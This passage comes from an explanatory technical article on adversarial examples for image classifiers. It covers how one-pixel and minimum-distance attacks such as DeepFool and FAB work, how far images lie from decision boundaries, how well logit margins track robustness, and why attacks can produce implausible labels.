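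That explanation accounts well for the lower success rates. It is less good at explaining why three different networks should all end within about five points of one half. But a control from the Kaggle experiment gives it some weight. Su and colleagues tried 100 random one-pixel changes on each picture and recorded the highest wrong-class score. On AllConv this succeeded for 49.70 per cent of the pictures, at a mean confidence of 87.73 per cent, which is higher than the real attack managed. So high scores were easy to get from that network on those pictures, without any search that aimed for 90 per cent. (Keeping the best of 100 tries is itself a rule that favours high scores.)

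The February 2018 version of Su and colleagues' paper gives the Kaggle threshold as 50 per cent, but the final version, of October 2019, gives it as 90. Both versions report the same mean confidences, 79.40 per cent for AllConv and 75.02 per cent for NiN, so at least one description of the rule must be wrong for those results. If the true threshold was 50 per cent, the two experiments had nearly the same rule, and most of the difference between them would have to come from the pictures and the networks.

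The low scores on the original CIFAR-10 are what the final paper's stopping rule would produce, so they are not evidence that the networks were uncertain. It is unclear how much a 90 per cent rule contributed to the higher Kaggle scores.

### Why AlexNet's wrong answers scored 23 per cent

The ImageNet result has the lowest confidence and the smallest sample. Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet with 105 pictures, according to the final version of their paper. They resized each picture to 227 by 227 pixels, and a run could stop early when the true class fell below 5 per cent. The program then checked whether another class had the highest score. The success rate of 16.04 per cent amounts to about 17 pictures, though no whole number out of 105 gives exactly that rate, while 17 out of 106 does. The mean confidence of 22.91 per cent is an average over only those successes, and a different sample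 could easily shift that average by several points.

Su and colleagues attribute the low confidence to their objective, which "only focuses on decreasing the probability of the true class". They expect other objectives to give different results, and the arithmetic of softmax supports their view.

Suppose AlexNet gives a photograph 40 per cent for the true class and 14 for the runner-up, with the other 46 spread over many classes. If only the logit of the true class falls, the probability it loses is divided among the other classes in proportion to what they already have. The label changes when the true class and the runner-up tie at 18.9 per cent. When the true class reaches 5 per cent, after a logit drop of 2.54, the runner-up has 22.2 per cent. Even if the true class fell to zero, the runner-up would have only 23.3 per cent, its original share of the probability outside the true class.

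An attack that raised the runner-up's logit by the same 2.54 would give that class a confidence of 67 per cent. Both attacks use the same photograph, but only this one has an objective that rewards a higher score for the winning class. A real one-pixel change moves all the logits at once, so this is only a sketch of what happened in AlexNet, but it shows how the objective can produce a modest score without any special weakness in the attack.

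The objective can't be the whole explanation. On the original CIFAR-10, separate untargeted attacks on 500 pictures gave mean confidences of 56.57, 60.08 and 53.58 per cent on AllConv, NiN and VGG16, slightly higher than those from the targeted attacks. Su and colleagues don't specify which probability the program tracked in those runs. Still, with ten classes, an untargeted attack usually shifted most of the lost probability to one class, whereas on AlexNet it could spread across 999 other classes.

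Successful ImageNet attacks took an average of 25,600 evaluations, or 64 generations of 400 candidates. Since no run could exceed 100 generations, more than a third of these attacks must have stopped early, with the true class below 5 per cent. In such a run, a winner at 22.91 per cent would lead the true class by at least ln(22.91/5), or 1.52. The two would be far from tied, though a third class may have been close behind the winner.

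### What changed between the versions

Su and colleagues also infer from the 22.91 per cent that the output had become almost uniform. The limits on the effective number of classes show that the winning score alone can't establish this. The inference seems to come from the February 2018 version of the paper, which reported success on 41.22 per cent of the ImageNet pictures at a mean confidence of 5.52 per cent. That version already included the sentence about an almost uniform output, next to this much lower score (given there as 5.53).

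Describing the scores as "uniform" made more sense in the earlier version, where the top class had 5.53 per cent and at least 19 classes had to share the probability. The final version kept the sentence but changed the number to 22.91 per cent, at which five classes are enough. "Uniform" was too strong even for the earlier figure, because the top class would still have 58 times the score of each other class if the others split the remaining probability equally.

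| | February 2018 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 600, from the validation set | 105, from the test set |
| Preparation | resized to 227 by 227, method not stated | converted from JPEG to PNG, then resized with a nearest-pixel filter |
| Early stop | true class below 5% | true class below 5% |
| Success rate | 41.22% | 16.04% |
| Mean confidence | 5.52% | 22.91% |
| Mean change per colour channel | 101 | 158 |
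| Mean number of evaluations | 25,600 | 25,600 |

The paper doesn't explain why the results changed so much. The objective and the stopping rule didn't change, so they can't explain a fourfold difference in confidence. The printed formula for new candidates did change, from 0.5 × (b + c) to 0.5 × (b − c), but the earlier form is probably a misprint. If the program had added b and c, the average candidate would have doubled in every generation and soon fallen outside the image. The AllConv results on Kaggle were also the same under both formulas.

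How the pictures were prepared is a better candidate. Su and colleagues added a description of this to the final version and warned that a different method, such as cropping the centre instead of resizing, can affect both AlexNet's accuracy and the attack's success. A network given pictures in an unfamiliar form may well spread its confidence more evenly across classes, making its answer easier to change. That would fit a high success rate at a very low confidence, but it is a guess, and the change of sample could have contributed too. The count of 25,600 evaluations is also suspicious because it is identical for two different samples. Su and colleagues may have carried the figure over, and that possibility weakens the inference about early stopping.

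The 22.91 per cent figure is an average over about 17 pictures, from a search that was not designed to make any wrong class win by much. Anyone who cites it should also give the version, the sample and the objective.

### When confidence reaches 100 per cent

A score of 100 per cent doesn't show how strong an attack is, because the softmax probability soon nears its maximum while the logit can keep rising. As an attack raises the logit of one class, that class's probability p_t rises at a rate of p_t × (1 − p_t). This rate is 0.25 when p_t is 50 per cent, about 0.01 at 99 per cent, and almost zero after that.

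Ozbulak and colleagues call the results over-optimised examples. Their simple method calculates at each step how the logit of the target class responds to each pixel, then changes all the pixels slightly to raise that logit. It does not stop when the label changes. This method produced the three "radio" pictures with a confidence of 1 and logits of up to about 4,000. They began as a photograph of an arctic fox, with logits of about 20 for the fox and 5 for the next class. The highest logit for "radio" on any genuine picture in the ImageNet validation set was about 23.

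To see whether those invisible differences mattered, the team measured transfer, meaning whether a picture made against one network also fools another. They took 2,500 validation pictures that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly, attacked each network for 500 steps, and tested the pictures on the other two networks throughout. The attacked network's confidence jumped to 100 per cent almost at once, but the share of pictures that fooled the other networks kept rising long afterwards, as did the logits.

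The team dropped every picture that still failed to transfer after 500 steps, which removed between 200 and 500 pictures for each pair of networks. The share that transfers therefore reaches 100 per cent by construction, so the experiment can't show that every picture would transfer given enough steps. It does show that the attack kept changing the pictures in ways that affected other networks after the softmax score had stopped moving. Logits are a better guide in that range, and *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* proposes to detect over-optimised examples by their abnormal logits. But logits are imperfect too, since the average logits fell quickly when Ozbulak and colleagues raised several classes together.

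In a poster on the same work, Ozbulak and colleagues say that people testing defences commonly keep the adversarial examples with high confidence in the target class and discard the rest as weak. That filter would discard a picture that a two-class attack had held at 57 per cent confidence with logits above 500, and it could not rank pictures that all had 100 per cent confidence.

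## Measuring how far the image was from the boundary

How easy an image is to attack depends on its input margin, which is its distance from the nearest decision boundary. The altered image's winning score does not measure this distance, because a minimum-distance attack can end at 51 per cent whether the original was robust or fragile. To tell the two apart, one has to measure how far the attack moved the image.

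### The distance formula

In a linear classifier, the measurement takes one division for each rival class. Such a classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z_i = w_i · x + b_i

Here w_i is the list of weights for class i, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. If i is the winning class and j a rival, a change δ to the picture alters their logit gap by (w_i − w_j) · δ. Among all changes of a given L2 length, the one that points directly against w_i − w_j lowers the gap most. The gap then falls by the length of δ times the length of w_i − w_j, and it reaches zero at

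L2 distance to the boundary with j = (z_i − z_j) / (L2 norm of w_i − w_j)

The input margin is the smallest of these distances over all the rivals.

A neural network is nonlinear, but it usually behaves almost linearly within a small enough neighbourhood of an image. The gradient of the gap then takes the place of w_i − w_j. It gives the rate at which the gap changes with each pixel value, and dividing the gap by the gradient's L2 norm estimates the distance to the boundary.

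Two images with the same confidence score can be at different distances from the boundary. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images both have a gap of 4, and the top two classes hold nearly all the probability, so the winning class has about 98 per cent in each. If the gradient norm is 2 for the first image and 20 for the second, their distances are about 2.0 and 0.2. Spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, the first distance is a change of about nine grey levels out of 255 per value, and the second is less than one.

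Changing the temperature divides the gap and the gradient by the same number, so their ratio stays the same, as it should, since the boundary hasn't moved.

### Why a change of one grey level can be enough

For the L-infinity norm, the divisor is different. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to change every value by exactly ε, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Every one of these changes lowers the gap, and together they lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which is the gradient's L1 norm. So

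L-infinity distance = gap / (L1 norm of the gradient)

A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. If their average absolute gradient is 0.01, the L1 norm is about 1,505, and changing each value by 6/1,505, or about 0.004, closes a gap of 6. A change of about one grey level in each value is therefore enough to overturn the original label, even though its confidence may have been 99.8 per cent.

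Each value contributes only about 0.00004 to the fall, but all 150,528 contributions have the same sign. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because most of its contributions cancel. If every gradient had a size of exactly 0.01, random signs would typically move the gap by about 0.015 instead of 6. A boundary can therefore be very close in one direction and still be hard to hit by accident. (Whether this adding-up explains why networks are so vulnerable is disputed.)

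Both formulas leave out the limits on pixel values. A pixel that is already white cannot get brighter, so the nearest valid image on the boundary may be a little farther away than the formulas suggest.

### DeepFool, step by step

The gradient changes as the picture moves, so an estimate made at the original can miss the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dealt with this by repeating the estimate along the way. Their attack works as follows:

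1. Start from the original picture.
2. For every other class, calculate the gap between the original class and that class, and the gradient of the gap, at the current picture.
3. Divide each gap by the L2 norm of its gradient, and pick the class with the smallest result.
4. Move the picture straight towards that class's estimated boundary, by the estimated distance.
5. If the label has not changed, return to step 2 from the new picture.
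6. Add up all the moves and multiply the total by 1.02.

The final multiplication is there because the search often lands on the boundary itself. An overshoot of 2 per cent carries the picture across.

For the picture with a gap of 4 and a gradient norm of 20, the first move is 0.2 long. If the boundary curves away, a gap of 0.5 might remain, and the gradient norm might have dropped to 10. The second move is then 0.05 long, and the total is 0.25 if both moves point the same way. The overshoot adds 0.005, which at a gradient norm of 10 gives the new class a lead of 0.05 and a confidence of at most 51.2 per cent. That score comes from the overshoot and the slope at the boundary, so it doesn't show that the picture moved 0.25.

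The class DeepFool picks in step 3 may not be the runner-up. If the runner-up has a gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 4, its boundary is 0.5 away. A third class with a gap of 3 and a gradient norm of 10 is only 0.3 away, so DeepFool moves the image toward that class instead. This is one way an implausible class can become the new label. The choice also depends on how many classes the software tests. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents an early collection of attacks, lists this number as one of DeepFool's settings. Testing fewer classes saves time on ImageNet but can leave out the class with the nearest boundary.

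DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, its average change had an L2 length equal to 0.19 per cent of the image's, compared with 2.3 per cent on a CIFAR-10 NiN network. Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser found changes almost as small on the NiN network, at 2.4 per cent, but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

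The team also tried the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same amount in a single step. Its distance on GoogLeNet was 4.7 per cent, about 25 times DeepFool's, but the comparison favours DeepFool because moving every value equally suits the L-infinity norm better than L2. The team also used one step size for all pictures, the smallest that fooled 90 per cent of them, so most pictures moved further than necessary. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the sign method's L-infinity distances were only two to three times DeepFool's.

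A crude measurement can lead to a wrong conclusion. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the NiN network further on images made with the sign method and tracked its robustness with both the sign method and DeepFool. The sign method exaggerated the effect of the training and did not detect the loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first extra round.

### Any successful attack gives an upper bound

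An adversarial example at a distance of 0.25 from the original image proves only that the boundary is at most 0.25 away. At every step, DeepFool moves toward the class that appears nearest to the current point, and its inventors acknowledge that it may miss the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the image's distance from the boundary, even if it wasn't designed to keep the change small. A one-pixel attack on AlexNet shows that the image's L2 distance from the boundary was at most 1.73, the length of a change from black to white in a single pixel. Measured by the number of changed pixels, the distance was exactly one, because any change affects at least one pixel.

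Someone who has only the original image and an adversarial version misclassified with 99 per cent confidence can tighten the upper bound on the distance to the boundary by blending the two equally and checking the label. If the label is still wrong, there is a crossing before the halfway point, so they can test a quarter of the way next. If it is right, they can test three quarters. Ten halvings locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the original change. If the correct class led by 4 logits in the original, the wrong class led by 4.6 in the adversarial version, and the logits changed evenly along the line, the crossing would be 46 or 47 per cent of the way along. The full change would then be more than twice the distance to the crossing. Even that distance is only an upper bound, since the boundary may be closer in a different direction.

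### Which attacks to use in 2026

No single minimum-distance attack is best on every network and picture, so current practice is to run several. AttackBench runs a pool of attacks and keeps, for each picture, the smallest change that any of them found. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build on this method and call the result the attack frontier. It is the tightest upper bound the pool can give on the image's distance from the boundary, though a stronger attack could still lower it.

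Their own contribution is to choose which attacks to run when computation is limited. They measure computation in queries, which are forward or backward passes through the network, and give each attack only as many as it can use well. Some attacks needed 100 or 200 queries instead of the permitted 1,000. They tested the resulting groups of attacks on 13 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, against AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that the public ranking RobustBench uses at a set budget. In the L2 norm, a group with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks, though AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In the L-infinity norm, a group matched or beat it on 10 of the 13.

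Testing at a single perturbation budget also loses information, because the ranking of two networks can depend on the budget chosen. One network may misclassify most images once changes slightly exceed the budget, while another's accuracy falls gradually. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. For a single image, the smallest adversarial distance found is therefore much more informative than "survived an attack at 8/255".

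FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) is an individual attack that researchers have often used to measure margins. Like DeepFool, it steps repeatedly to an estimated boundary, but it also pulls each step back towards the original image to keep the search from drifting away. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that FAB reliably reaches the closest boundary point in its vicinity if it has enough steps, though there may be a closer one elsewhere.

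FAB, DeepFool and the attack of Carlini and Wagner all need gradients. An analyst who can see only labels can use HopSkipJump instead. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves along the boundary towards the original. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) report in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* that the distances it finds are close to those found by stronger attacks with full access to the network.

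### What a certified lower bound adds

A failed attack proves very little, because a better one may succeed. Proving that no attack can succeed within some distance requires a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. The gradient at the original image alone is not enough to establish that bound, because the network might become much steeper a short distance away.

A Lipschitz constant rules this out. It is a limit on how fast a logit can change anywhere. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, use it to prove a simple guarantee. Let L_y be the constant for the correct class and L_max the largest constant for any class. The worst that a change of size ε can do is to lower the correct logit by L_y × ε and raise a rival's by L_max × ε, so the label is safe as long as the gap exceeds the sum of the two. Rearranged,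 this gives

distance ≥ gap / (L_y + L_max)

The original bound uses the L-infinity norm, but the argument works for any norm if the constants use the same one. For the picture with a gap of 4, if both L2 constants were 50, the distance to the boundary would be at least 0.04. DeepFool found a change of 0.25, so the true margin would lie between 0.04 and 0.25. The first estimate, 0.2, is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound.

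The interval is wide because a Lipschitz constant has to cover the network's steepest point, which may be far from the picture. A tight constant is also hard to calculate. Formal verification can do better by working through the network's arithmetic and proving that no picture within a given distance gets a different label. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, put the practical limit of exact methods at about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network calculates. Faster methods use conservative approximations, so they may fail to certify a picture that is safe, and larger networks are still difficult for them. Most published margins are therefore upper bounds with no accompanying lower bound.

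### Can the logit margin stand in for the distance?

Running several attacks on every image is slow, while computing the logit margin takes one subtraction. If images with large logit margins were also far from the boundary, we could use the margin to estimate distance without running the attacks.

For a linear classifier with two classes, ranking pictures by confidence also ranks them by distance from the boundary. Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that this distance equals the logit of the winning score, ln(p / (1 − p)), divided by the norm of the weights, which is the same for every picture. They expected the relationship to hold in deep networks and used it to build an attack that guesses whether a picture was in the training set. Using distances alone, the attack did at least as well as one that used confidence scores. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since the two measures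 could give similar results for membership and still differ on many individual pictures.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) assumes that the distance to the boundary is proportional to the largest logit. This can't be right in general, because adding 10 to every logit raises the largest one without moving any boundary. The logit margin avoids that problem, but it leaves out the gradient, which made a tenfold difference in the example. Xu and colleagues warn that a larger logit margin doesn't always mean a larger distance.

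In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After every round of training, they used DeepFool to measure how far 1,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures were from the decision boundary. The average distances jumped after the first round and then fell, and they kept falling late in training, when the error rate had almost stopped improving. Test pictures were no closer to the boundary than training pictures.

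Guo and colleagues had found that this late stage of training makes networks more confident. If the logit gap grows while the distance shrinks, the gradient must be growing faster than the gap. A network can therefore become more confident about an image even as the change needed to make it misclassify that image gets smaller.

Mickisch and colleagues also found that misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. The networks usually gave both kinds high confidence, so distance separated right answers from wrong ones better than the scores did. The team describes the preprint as work in progress and omits its CIFAR-10 results, so the evidence comes from two easy datasets. The distances are upper bounds computed with DeepFool. When DeepFool failed on an image, the team added random noise and tried again, which probably loosened some of the bounds.

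When adversarial training was used, with attacked images making up half of each batch, average distances to the boundary fell far less on Fashion-MNIST than under ordinary training, and on MNIST they were nearly twice as long. But the boundary can move closer to some images even when the average distance grows. Xu and colleagues examined single steps of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that, in each of two networks, the boundary moved closer to about 29 per cent of the images that were already within 8/255 of it.

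### Margin consistency in robust models

Ngnawé and colleagues tested the shortcut directly on robust models. They call a model margin-consistent if the logit margin and the input margin rank all pictures in the same order. A cut-off on the logit margin can separate fragile pictures from the rest, whatever distance is used to define "fragile", if and only if the model is margin-consistent. If picture A is closer to the boundary than picture B but has a larger logit margin, any cut-off that flags A as fragile also flags B.

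They took 19 robust models for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench, and ran FAB on all 10,000 test pictures with no limit on the size of the change. As a check, they compared the share of pictures that were correctly labelled and had a distance above 8/255 with AutoAttack's result at that budget. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100, so the distances were probably close to correct. They also ran smaller tests on ten CIFAR-10 models trained for the L2 norm and on five ImageNet models.

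Their main measure is Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of picture pairs that the two margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a correlation of 0.74 means the margins agree on 87 per cent of pairs. The researchers also measured how well the logit margin identifies fragile pictures, those for which FAB found a new label within a set distance. In the table, the detection score is the chance that a random fragile picture has a smaller logit margin than a random sturdy one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. False alarms are sturdy pictures flagged by a cut-off set to catch 95 per cent of the fragile ones.

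| Models | Set distance | Rank correlation | Detection score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 models | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93 to 98% | 13 to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, model of Ding and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, model of Xu and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 models | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94 to 98% | 12 to 30% |
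| CIFAR-10, 10 models | L2, 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 96 to 99% | 6 to 22% |
| ImageNet, 5 models (1,000 pictures) | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91 to 96% | 25 to 36% |

For most of these models, the logit margin is a good but far from perfect guide to which images are fragile. A likely reason is that a network's last layer is linear, so the distance formula is exact for the features that reach it. If the earlier layers roughly preserve distances to the boundary, an image's distance from the boundary in feature space reflects its distance in pixel space. Ngnawé and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the distances they measured between features correlate with both margins.

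The two failures could not have been predicted from the models' accuracy. The model of Xu and colleagues resisted AutoAttack on 63.89 per cent of pictures, among the best results in the study, while a CIFAR-100 model that resisted on only 18.95 per cent had a correlation of 0.83. Both failing models came from training methods designed to enlarge the input margin itself, but the methods can't fully explain the failures, because an L2 model from Ding and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.66.

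The failing models' features still contained information about distance to the boundary. A small extra network, trained on the features and measured distances of 5,000 pictures, learned a substitute score that raised the correlations from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62.

A logit-margin cut-off chosen for one model does not work for another. To catch 95 per cent of the images within 8/255 of the boundary, the cut-off had to be 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 model and 11.04 for another. An image with a margin of 5 would therefore count as robust in the first model and fragile in the second.

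The team also recorded the logit margins of the adversarial examples that FAB returned. In most models, 99 per cent of these margins were below 0.2, which limits confidence in the top class to 55 per cent. They were well under the cut-offs, so the same rule would have flagged the adversarial examples as fragile too. We can't infer from this whether the rule would work against an attacker who keeps going past the boundary. In four CIFAR-10 models, the 99th percentile was higher, between 0.61 and 1.64. Some of FAB's examples for those models may have been well past the boundary, in which case their distances are overestimates.

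Later work has used the idea more than tested it. Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied it to microscope slides of lung tumours and report rank correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. Those correlations are between logits and features inside the network, so they don't show whether either tracks the distance in pixels. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares the logit margin with a different test, whether a label stays the same under disturbances such as random noise. Random noise seldom points at the nearest boundary, so a label can stay the same under heavy noise and still change after a tiny deliberate alteration to the image.

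None of this supports using the shortcut on an ordinary network such as AlexNet. Ngnawé and colleagues left such networks out because, they argued, nearly every picture lies close to a boundary, so a ranking would barely separate them. When an ordinary network misclassifies a picture, the distance has to be measured with an attack.

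## Finding which class lies across the boundary and why it can be implausible

A minimum-distance attack returns a new label as well as a distance. The label depends on which boundary the attack reached, and the nearest boundary need not belong to the most similar class. The label on a photograph of a dog can therefore change to "teapot" even though "wolf" would seem a more understandable error. Such an implausible label does not by itself show that the network has learned nothing.

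### A dog that is closer to "teapot" than to "wolf"

Suppose a three-class classifier assigns a photograph of a dog logits of 10 for dog, 8 for wolf and 3 for teapot. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 88.0, 11.9 and 0.08 per cent, so wolf is 148 times as probable as teapot.

To estimate each distance, divide the logit gap by the L2 norm of its gradient, here 1 for wolf and 5 for teapot.

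| Rival class | Logit gap | Gradient norm | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Teapot | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |

The boundary with teapot is closer than the boundary with wolf, although teapot's logit is much lower. Teapot's logit gap is 3.5 times wolf's, so its boundary is closer whenever its gradient norm is more than 3.5 times wolf's.

Such a difference in gradients can arise because the gradient of the gap is the gradient of the dog logit minus the gradient of the rival's logit. Dogs and wolves share fur, ears and muzzles, so a change that lowers the dog logit will often lower the wolf logit too and barely change the gap. Dogs and teapots share very little. If each logit's gradient has length 3.5, dog and teapot gradients at right angles give the gap's gradient a norm of 4.95, while dog and wolf gradients that point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96,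 give 0.99. Similarity between two classes therefore tends to make the gap smaller, which shortens the distance to the boundary, but it also tends to make the gap's gradient smaller, which lengthens that distance.

Now move the photograph 1.4 towards the teapot boundary. The dog logit falls to 6, the teapot logit rises to 6 and the wolf logit falls to 5.5, which gives 38, 38 and 23 per cent. One more tiny step and the absurd class wins, with a modest 38 per cent, because wolf still holds almost a quarter of the probability. (The gap between dog and wolf has shrunk by 1.5. A constant gradient norm of 1 would allow only 1.4, so this network can't be exactly linear.)

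The nearest class can also depend on the norm used to measure distance. If the gradients' L1 norms were 50 for wolf and 150 for teapot, the L-infinity distances would be 0.040 and 0.047, and wolf would be the nearer class instead.

### How often the wrong class is an unrelated one

The example shows that an absurd class can be the nearest one, but not that this is common. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied the wrong labels themselves in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They used 19,025 validation pictures that seven networks all labelled correctly. The networks ranged from AlexNet to two vision transformers, then a new design.

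The team used the attack of Carlini and Wagner with κ = 20, and projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack that takes many small steps and pulls the picture back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Each attack aimed at a chosen wrong class on one network, and the team then tested the altered picture on the others. The attack counted as a targeted transfer if the second network also gave the chosen class, and as an untargeted transfer if it gave a different wrong class. On ImageNet, untargeted transfer is far more common than targeted transfer, and the study concentrates on the untargeted cases.

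Of 289,244 adversarial examples, 59.6 per cent received a label that the second network had ranked in its top three for the unaltered picture, and 71.1 per cent received one from its top five. Since the correct class ranks first, the top five includes only four of the 999 wrong classes, and a random choice among the wrong classes would pick one of those four 0.4 per cent of the time. The top-five share was almost the same for both attacks, at 71.5 per cent for PGD and 70.5 per cent for Carlini and Wagner's.

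Ozbulak and colleagues also checked whether the new label was related to the old one. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, so every class belongs to larger collections such as "canine" or "bird". The table compares the share of adversarial examples whose new label stayed in the same collection as the old one with the share expected if the wrong class were chosen at random.

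| Collection | Classes | Stayed in collection | Expected by chance | New label in clean top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Musical instrument | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% | 74.1% |
| Building | 14 | 19.3% | 1.3% | 76.5% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

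The network usually mistakes adversarial images of animals for related animals. It almost never mistakes mechanisms for other mechanisms, yet 63.8 per cent of the adversarial mechanism images still received a label from the network's top five predictions for the clean image. A class can therefore be far from the original class in WordNet even though the network already ranked it highly. This can happen because WordNet groups things by what they are, and two mechanisms need not look alike.

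Ordinary errors also tend to be confusions between similar classes. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) reports that a network sorting unattacked pictures into ten broad groups was 96.52 per cent accurate, while one choosing among 253 narrower classes was 71.18 per cent accurate. Most of the second network's errors were therefore probably between classes in the same group.

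The ImageNet study provides limited evidence about the nearest boundary. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 38/255, almost five times the 8/255 common in robustness tests, and each attack followed the gradients of a different network from the one that gave the final label. The results therefore show which labels images receive after large perturbations that may not point towards the closest boundary.

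In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) attacked each network directly, with a budget of 8/255. They grouped similar classes into superclasses and measured the share of pictures whose predicted label fell in the correct superclass. An ordinary untargeted attack cut this share from 87.5 to 26.5 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 20 superclasses of five classes each, and from 81.7 to 12.2 per cent on ImageNet.

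Kumano and colleagues conclude that standard attacks typically cause confusion within a superclass. This is hard to reconcile with their CIFAR-100 results, where only 26.5 per cent of the pictures stayed within the right superclass. That share is still far above chance, because only four of the 99 wrong classes belong to the right superclass. The ImageNet figure is less informative, because the average superclass there has only 1.79 classes and many pictures have no related class to move to.

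The stopping rule also affects which class an attack finds. The program stopped only when the predicted label was outside the picture's original superclass, so an attack that first changed the label from Persian cat to Siamese cat would continue. A program that stopped at the first wrong label would probably have found closely related classes more often.

### Robust models and the few classes that attacks reach

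For robust models the best evidence comes from Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. They ran untargeted attacks on 19 such models for CIFAR-10 and averaged the results. A few pairs of classes accounted for much of the confusion. Of the cars that changed label, 60 per cent became trucks. Ships took 45 per cent of the planes, and cats took 44 per cent of the dogs. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would give 11 per cent each. (Su and colleagues also found cats easy to turn into dogs by changing one pixel.)

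Some of the frequently confused pairs look odd. The classifier labelled 31 per cent of the misclassified deer as frogs and 40 per cent of the misclassified frogs as deer. Schwinn and colleagues point out that pictures of the two often have similar backgrounds, as do pictures of planes and ships. This explanation is sensible, but they did not test it by swapping the backgrounds.

The narrow range of labels is partly due to the attack. Schwinn and colleagues designed a new objective, called Jitter, that adds random noise to the network's scores at each step so that the search tries more directions. On the model whose labels they plotted, Jitter reached noticeably more classes than the standard objective, so the older attacks had missed boundaries with other classes that were within reach. Jitter also found more errors on all 19 models than three established objectives did, within the same 8/255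 budget.

The same study shows that a model's confidence can distort measurements of its robustness. Two of the models were unusually confident, averaging 94.8 per cent on clean pictures, against 66.6 per cent for the normal models. Two others were so underconfident that even their most confident answer scored below 51 per cent. All four seemed robust to the usual attack, which is designed to raise the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the right class. Stronger attacks lowered their measured accuracy by more than 7 percentage points, a much larger correction than for the other 15 models.

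When logits are so large that the winning probability rounds to 1, the loss is exactly 0, and its gradient gives the attack no direction. When logits are very small, all the probabilities are similar, so the loss barely changes from one step to the next. In both cases the attack can stall even if a boundary is close.

An underconfident model by Jin and Rinard kept 52 per cent accuracy under the usual attack. When Schwinn and colleagues rescaled its logits to a fixed range before calculating the loss, accuracy fell to 18 per cent. Rescaling does not move the decision boundaries, so the model was no weaker than before. The full Jitter attack reduced accuracy to 7.54 per cent, and a longer run with restarts reduced it to 1.03 per cent. For such a model, a wrong label at 40 per cent confidence is unremarkable, because its confidence in correct answers is also below 51 per cent.

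### When the attacker picks the absurd class

The best-known absurd labels come from targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the label. Szegedy and colleagues chose "ostrich". In another widely reproduced example, a network labelled a picture of a tabby cat correctly with 88 per cent confidence and, after a small change to the picture, labelled it "guacamole" with 99 per cent. The result shows that the guacamole region is close to that photograph, but not that it is closer than the regions of other cats. In the worked example, an attacker who wanted "wolf" could have reached it at a distance of about 2.0, and the label would have looked sensible.

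How much the choice of target matters depends on the strength of the attack. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, gave each ImageNet class two targets, its most and least similar classes. They compared four ways of judging similarity: WordNet, the language models BERT and TinyLLAMA, and CLIP, which is trained on images and text. They then ran five attacks on three networks.

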